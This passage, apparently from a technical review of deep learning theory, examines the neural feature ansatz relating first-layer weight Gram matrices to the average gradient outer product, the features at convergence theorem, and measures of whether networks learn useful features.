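Where the ansatz holds, it links the fitted function's gradients to the weights. If those gradients are accurate, the top r eigenvectors of M nearly span the central subspace, by the Davis–Kahan theorem. Under the ansatz, WᵀW has the same eigenvectors in the same order, so its top r eigenvectors nearly span the subspace too. If the gradients have no irrelevant component, M is zero on the irrelevant directions, and so is WᵀW. Every inner weight vector then lies in the central subspace, and the hidden representation depends only on Ux. This argument requires accurate gradients, which a small test error alone does not guarantee.

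### Why gradient descent might produce it

Write the network as f(x) = g(Wx), and let k(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs of the m neurons. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = Wᵀk(x), so

M = WᵀKW, where K = E[k(x)k(x)ᵀ].

If K is a multiple of the identity, the ansatz holds with α = 1, but in general K isn't. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) tested whether WᵀW and M agree just because both contain W. They trained a network on the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁ with Gaussian inputs. After training, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and M was 0.93, although K was far from the identity. (This similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, divided by the root-sum-square of each.) The similarity fell to 0.53 when they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors,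 so training had also aligned W with K.

The form of the gradient suggests why. Each example x_i contributes a multiple of k_i x_iᵀ to the change in W, where k_i = k(x_i), and K is the average of k_i k_iᵀ over the same examples. Let V be the first small change in W and r_i the residual on example i. Up to constant factors,

VᵀV = Σ_ij r_i r_j (k_i·k_j) x_i x_jᵀ,

and VᵀKV is the same sum with k_i·k_j replaced by the average over l of (k_i·k_l)(k_l·k_j). Both factors tend to be large when k_i and k_j are similar, so the two matrices tend to agree.

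The two matrices agree exactly when all the k_i are equal. This happens if W starts at zero, because every example then gives the neurons the same input. Both matrices are then proportional to ssᵀ, where s = Σ_i r_i x_i. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to prove the ansatz for one gradient step from zero on any number of examples. After that step the k_i generally differ, so the proof no longer applies.

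Beaglehole and colleagues proved a similar result for random initial weights. They assumed inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a target with a linear part, infinite width, and a number of examples between roughly d and d². Under these assumptions, the correlation between the two matrices at the start of training tends to one. The leading term in the proof is again ssᵀ, so the theorem concerns the linear part of the target, which is the first direction gradient descent finds, and doesn't cover directions that emerge later.

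Large initial weights W₀ spoil the agreement between WᵀW and M, since WᵀW then consists mostly of W₀ᵀW₀, which is close to a multiple of the identity in a wide layer. After standard training from large weights on the five-coordinate target, WᵀW still resembled the identity, and M showed the relevant coordinates only faintly. The researchers then rescaled each layer's gradient to a fixed length, large for the first layer and tiny for the others, which forced the first layer's weights to change. Both matrices then resembled the target's own AGOP much more closely, and their similarity to each other was close to 1 whatever the size of the initial weights.

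### How well the ansatz fits real networks

Most published tests use the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each matrix's mean entry. α is 1 in the first and last rows of the table.

| Network | Task | Layers | Correlation of WᵀW with the AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, five hidden layers | 121 tabular datasets | each layer | median above 0.85 |
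| Fully connected | four attributes of faces in photographs | first | 0.970 to 0.998 |
| Fully connected, five hidden layers | rosy cheeks in photographs | second to fifth | above 0.78 |
| AlexNet and VGG13 (convolutional) | ImageNet | every convolutional layer | above 0.9 |

The first three rows come from Radhakrishnan and colleagues. For the tabular datasets, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, so the numbers measure the change in the weights. The convolutional results come from Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues' *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023). A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every small patch of an image, so they took gradients with respect to patches and averaged over all of them. They used networks that others had already trained with standard methods, which is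 a fairer test than using networks prepared for the purpose. Researchers have also found high correlations in recurrent networks and transformers.

High correlations can occur before training, so they are weaker evidence of feature learning than they seem. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.915 for an untrained network with five linear layers, using α = 1/5. Raising M to a small power makes its eigenvalues more equal, like those of the Gram matrix of random weights, which are already fairly equal. As a control, Radhakrishnan and colleagues also correlated the trained matrix with the initial one, and this correlation was consistently lower than the one with the AGOP.

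The cosine similarity can also stay close to 1 when the network misses a weak direction. For x₁² + 0.1x₂², the AGOP has 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal. If WᵀW had 4 and 0, the network would not depend on x₂, but the cosine similarity between the two matrices would still be 0.99995.

Most of a network's squared weight can lie along irrelevant directions even when the leading eigenvector of WᵀW is correct. Suppose the target depends on one direction in 1000 dimensions, and WᵀW equals 1 along that direction and 0.0104 along each of the other 999. Its leading eigenvector is exactly the relevant direction, and its cosine similarity with the AGOP of a function that varies only along that direction is 0.95. But the irrelevant directions together carry 10.4 times as much squared weight as the relevant one. A typical neuron has an overlap of only about 0.30 with the relevant direction, so its activity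 depends mostly on parts of the input that don't affect the target.

### Depth, and networks that break the rule

Tansley and colleagues worked out which power to expect in linear networks. Let a network compute W_L⋯W₁x, and call it balanced if W_lW_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} for every pair of adjacent layers. With two layers, the AGOP is

W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of the AGOP. Repeating the substitution for L layers gives W₁ᵀW₁ = M^(1/L). Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, keeps a balanced network balanced, so the relation then holds throughout training. If the network starts unbalanced, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance like e^(−2λt), and the relation holds in the limit.

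The power affects how visible weaker directions are in the weights. In a linear network with several outputs, if a direction's AGOP eigenvalue is a hundredth of the largest, its eigenvalue in W₁ᵀW₁ is a tenth of the largest with two layers and about 40 percent with five. The power doesn't change the eigenvectors, so it doesn't affect which subspace the network has learned.

In simulations with a single ReLU layer after the linear layers, the similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and the AGOP of the linear part peaked at α = 1/L, provided the network started balanced or had enough weight decay. Deeper networks took longer to align.

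With nonlinear neurons, even an exact fit can break the ansatz. Tansley and colleagues use the target ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs that fall equally often in each quadrant. Two neurons along the coordinate axes compute it exactly, and WᵀW is the identity. Each slope is 1 half the time, and both are 1 a quarter of the time, so

M = ¼ [2 1; 1 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are ¾ along (1, 1) and ¼ along (1, −1). No positive power makes them equal, so the ansatz fails. The neurons can't be in the wrong place either, because the target's creases fix their directions in any two-neuron network without biases.

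If x₁ and x₂ were two of 1000 inputs, the top two eigenvectors of both matrices would still span the right plane. The matrices differ only in how they weight directions within that plane, and the cosine similarity is still 0.89 for α = 1. The network's weights can therefore capture the right subspace even when proportionality fails.

The ansatz can also hold only because of a neuron that has no effect on the network's function. Adding a third neuron with inner weights (1, 1) and readout weight zero leaves the function unchanged but changes WᵀW to [2 1; 1 2], which is proportional to M.

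Tansley and colleagues also used weight decay to train ordinary ReLU networks with two to five layers on a target with five relevant directions in 20 dimensions. The singular values of the first-layer weights showed the target's low-rank structure at every depth, and more clearly with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. So the weights can recover a subspace in nonlinear networks where no theorem guarantees the ansatz.

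### A relation that weight decay forces

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative from the condition for training to stop. Suppose training minimizes the average loss plus (λ/2)‖W‖², and let ℓ′_i be the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output. Where the gradient with respect to W is zero,

λW + (1/n) Σ_i ℓ′_i k_i x_iᵀ = 0.

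Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ and using ∇f(x_i) = Wᵀk_i gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i ℓ′_i ∇f(x_i) x_iᵀ.

This is the features at convergence theorem (FACT). It does not involve raising a matrix to a power and requires no assumption about the data. It also holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, with that layer's input in place of x_i.

If a direction v is perpendicular to ∇f(x_i) at every training input, multiplying the equation by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives ‖Wv‖² = 0, so no neuron puts any weight on v. The inner weights must therefore lie in the central subspace if the fitted function doesn't vary in the irrelevant directions. This is another reason weight decay rules out the three-neuron network for x₁² and the six canceling neurons. In practice, fitted gradients have small components in the irrelevant directions, and dividing by a small λ can magnify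 them, so the weights on those directions aren't guaranteed to be small.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the relation on five-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. WᵀW generally correlated more strongly with the FACT matrix than with the AGOP. But the correlation with FACT was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the relation is of little use for following features as they develop. It also requires weight decay.

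The AGOP may usually work because, in kernel methods that learn a feature matrix, it and a version of the FACT matrix are sums over the same pairs of training examples. They differ only in how they weight each pair, and both weights measure how similar the two examples are. On addition modulo 61, the two sets of weights were almost linearly related (R² = 0.987). Across 120 tabular datasets, recursive feature machines averaged 85.1 percent accuracy with the AGOP and 85.2 percent with FACT, compared with 83.7 percent for a fixed kernel.

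The FACT and AGOP relations can give different results when an important direction matters only for rare inputs. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with the activation t² on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. All but one in 100,000 inputs were the point (1, 1, 0, 0), and the others had coordinates drawn from 0, 1 and 2. The AGOP is an average over inputs, so it depends mostly on the common point. The gradient there is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so nearly all of the AGOP lies in the first two coordinates. But the network also has to fit x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger, and most of its weight goes to the last two coordinates. At the end of training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.07 for the AGOP.

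Both relations connect the weights to the function the network computes, whether or not that function is the one we wanted. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it reached 90.8 percent accuracy on new images. The AGOP and the first-layer weights both indicated that the network relied on the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips lowered the accuracy by 3.7 percent, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27 percent.

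### How much the features changed

The second approach compares the network after training with the network before it. Göring and colleagues examined three kinds of measure.

The first measure is how much the tangent kernel changes during training. It takes the kernel's matrix over a set of inputs before and after training, centers both matrices, and subtracts their cosine similarity from one. The result is zero if the centered matrix changes at most by a positive scale factor, as in lazy training.

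The next criterion uses the last hidden layer. The similarities between its representations of different inputs also form a kernel, whose leading eigenfunctions are the patterns over inputs that the layer expresses most strongly. By this criterion, a network learns features if training changes the layer's representation. Göring and colleagues measure the strength of feature learning by counting how many leading eigenfunctions are needed to account for 95 percent of the fitted function. A small count means that the network relies on a few features that the layer expresses strongly.

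Feature dimensionality measures whether a feature has part of a layer to itself. If W_i is the vector of weights attached to feature i, and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to unit length, the dimensionality is

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)².

It equals 1 if W_i is perpendicular to the weights of every other feature, and ½ if W_i equals the weights of one other feature and is perpendicular to the rest.

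A measure of *useful* features should distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on shuffled labels. The change in the tangent kernel failed this test for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The count of eigenfunctions also failed, both for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on a staircase target. This is because a network that fits shuffled labels also organizes its last layer around its own output, and the count doesn't depend on whether that output is correct.

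The staircase target was a sum of eight products of binary inputs in 30 dimensions, with leap 1. Given at least about 3,000 examples, the tangent kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers rescaled the network's output by a constant factor, but the test error stayed largely the same. The output scale controls how lazy the training is, so it can change the measured strength of feature learning without making the features correspondingly more or less useful.

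Feature dimensionality was also an unreliable measure of whether a network had learned the right features. With 100 examples, its distribution was about the same for networks trained on true and shuffled labels, although their test losses were 6.3 and 9.5, respectively. With 20,000 examples, the losses were 0.0000002 and 6.4, yet the distribution in the final layer was a poor guide to which network would generalize. The distributions also changed with the output scale.

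### Measuring whether the change helped

Göring and colleagues propose a direct measure of quality, the feature learning gap, which is the test error of the network's initial tangent kernel minus that of the trained network, with the same number of examples. A positive gap means training the features did better than keeping them fixed. From about 1,000 examples, the staircase target showed the same large gap as the multi-index targets.

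With the maximal update parametrization, the test error and the number of examples the network needed to outperform its kernel stopped depending on width once the width exceeded a certain value. Under the standard parametrization, that number did vary with width, which the researchers attribute to poorly chosen training settings. Width beyond what the target requires therefore neither improved nor damaged the features in these experiments.

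The gap is limited as an explanation of test error because it is computed from that error. It also depends on how well the initial kernel suits the target. On CIFAR-10, much of the target lies in the leading eigenfunctions of the convolutional tangent kernel, which favor smooth and local patterns. The kernel does well there without feature training, so a small gap doesn't mean the network's features are bad.

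Göring and colleagues got better results by modifying the eigenfunction measure. They counted how many leading eigenfunctions of the trained last layer are needed to express the target, rather than the fitted function. On the staircase target, this number closely tracked the test error. The quality of the features depends on how they relate to the target, so comparing the network with its own earlier state can't measure it.

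Leonardo Petrini and colleagues argued in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) that learning features can even hurt performance, using smooth random functions on a sphere and fully connected networks for images. They attribute this to feature learning concentrating the fitted function on a few neurons, which helps if the target varies in only a few directions. But the target x₁² + … + x_d² has no special direction, so the directions of those few neurons depend on chance features of the training sample. The resulting function is less smooth than one that a kernel spreads over all directions.

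Later work by Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues also found that good generalization and kernel change can happen at different times. In what they call misgrokking, a network generalizes well while it still behaves like a kernel method, then generalizes worse as its kernel changes late in training. Göring and colleagues cite this result as further evidence that the kernel can change without generalization improving.

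### A check for targets with known directions

When we have built the target ourselves, we know U and can test recovery directly. Three measurements, each on the trained network, are enough to separate the main cases:

1. Test error: the mean squared error on fresh inputs, divided by the variance of the target. Predicting a constant gives at best 1.
2. AGOP angle: the largest principal angle between the central subspace and the top r eigenvectors of the AGOP, computed on fresh inputs.
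3. Weight overlap: the share of the squared inner weights that lies in the central subspace, ‖WUᵀ‖²/‖W‖². For random weights it is about r/d, or 0.002 for two directions in 1000 dimensions.

All three are worth repeating on the untrained network and on a copy trained with shuffled labels, for comparison. The overlap should exclude neurons with zero readout weight, since they do not affect the function.

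| Test error | AGOP angle | Weight overlap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | small | high | The network has found the directions and fitted the link function. |
| low | small | low | The function varies in the right directions, but the hidden layer doesn't favor them. Frozen random neurons with a well-fitted readout can do this. |
| low | large | low | The fit is close in value but not in slope, as with a fine ripple, or a weak direction is missing. |
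| high | small | high | The directions are there, but the readout or the activation can't match the link function. |
| high | small | low | The gradients reveal the directions before the network can predict well. |
| high | large | low | The network hasn't found the directions, or not all of them. |
| low or high | large | high | The function fails to register a relevant direction, or steep irrelevant slopes come from small weights. |

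The fourth row describes the single GeLU neuron in phase retrieval, which aligned with the target's direction but still had a large error. Fitting a new readout on more neurons along the same direction would help. The fifth row can describe a wide network in the lazy regime. The remedy is to project the inputs onto the top AGOP eigenvectors and fit again, as with the kernel predictor that Zhu and colleagues studied.

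The case in the last row is uncommon because the gradients are linear combinations of the inner weight vectors. If all of these vectors lie in the central subspace, so does every gradient. The AGOP can then fail only by having too few sizable eigenvalues, for instance because the readout doesn't use one direction or the activation is a step function with zero slope.

When the target depends on more than one direction, a single number can be misleading. A network that has found the first of two directions but missed the second has a largest angle near 90 degrees, as does a network that has found neither. Yet its weight overlap can be close to 1, because the overlap doesn't depend on which relevant direction the weights favor. It is therefore better to list all r principal angles for both WᵀW and the AGOP.

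If the test error is high, the angle is large and the overlap is low, it also helps to measure the overlap again later in training, because the weights can improve while the error stays high, as happens on parities. If the overlap is rising above its initial value, more steps may be enough. If it stays at its initial value, the network may need more examples or a different loss.

If the overlap is close to 1, the hidden representation depends almost entirely on Ux, and we need no separate test. At intermediate overlaps, we can test how much the representation depends on the irrelevant part of each input. If the inputs are Gaussian, we keep the component inside the central subspace, redraw the rest, and compare the hidden activities before and after. The correlation between a neuron's input w·x before and after the redraw equals the fraction of w's squared length that lies in the central subspace.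 In the 1000-dimensional example with a cosine similarity of 0.95, that correlation is only about 0.09.
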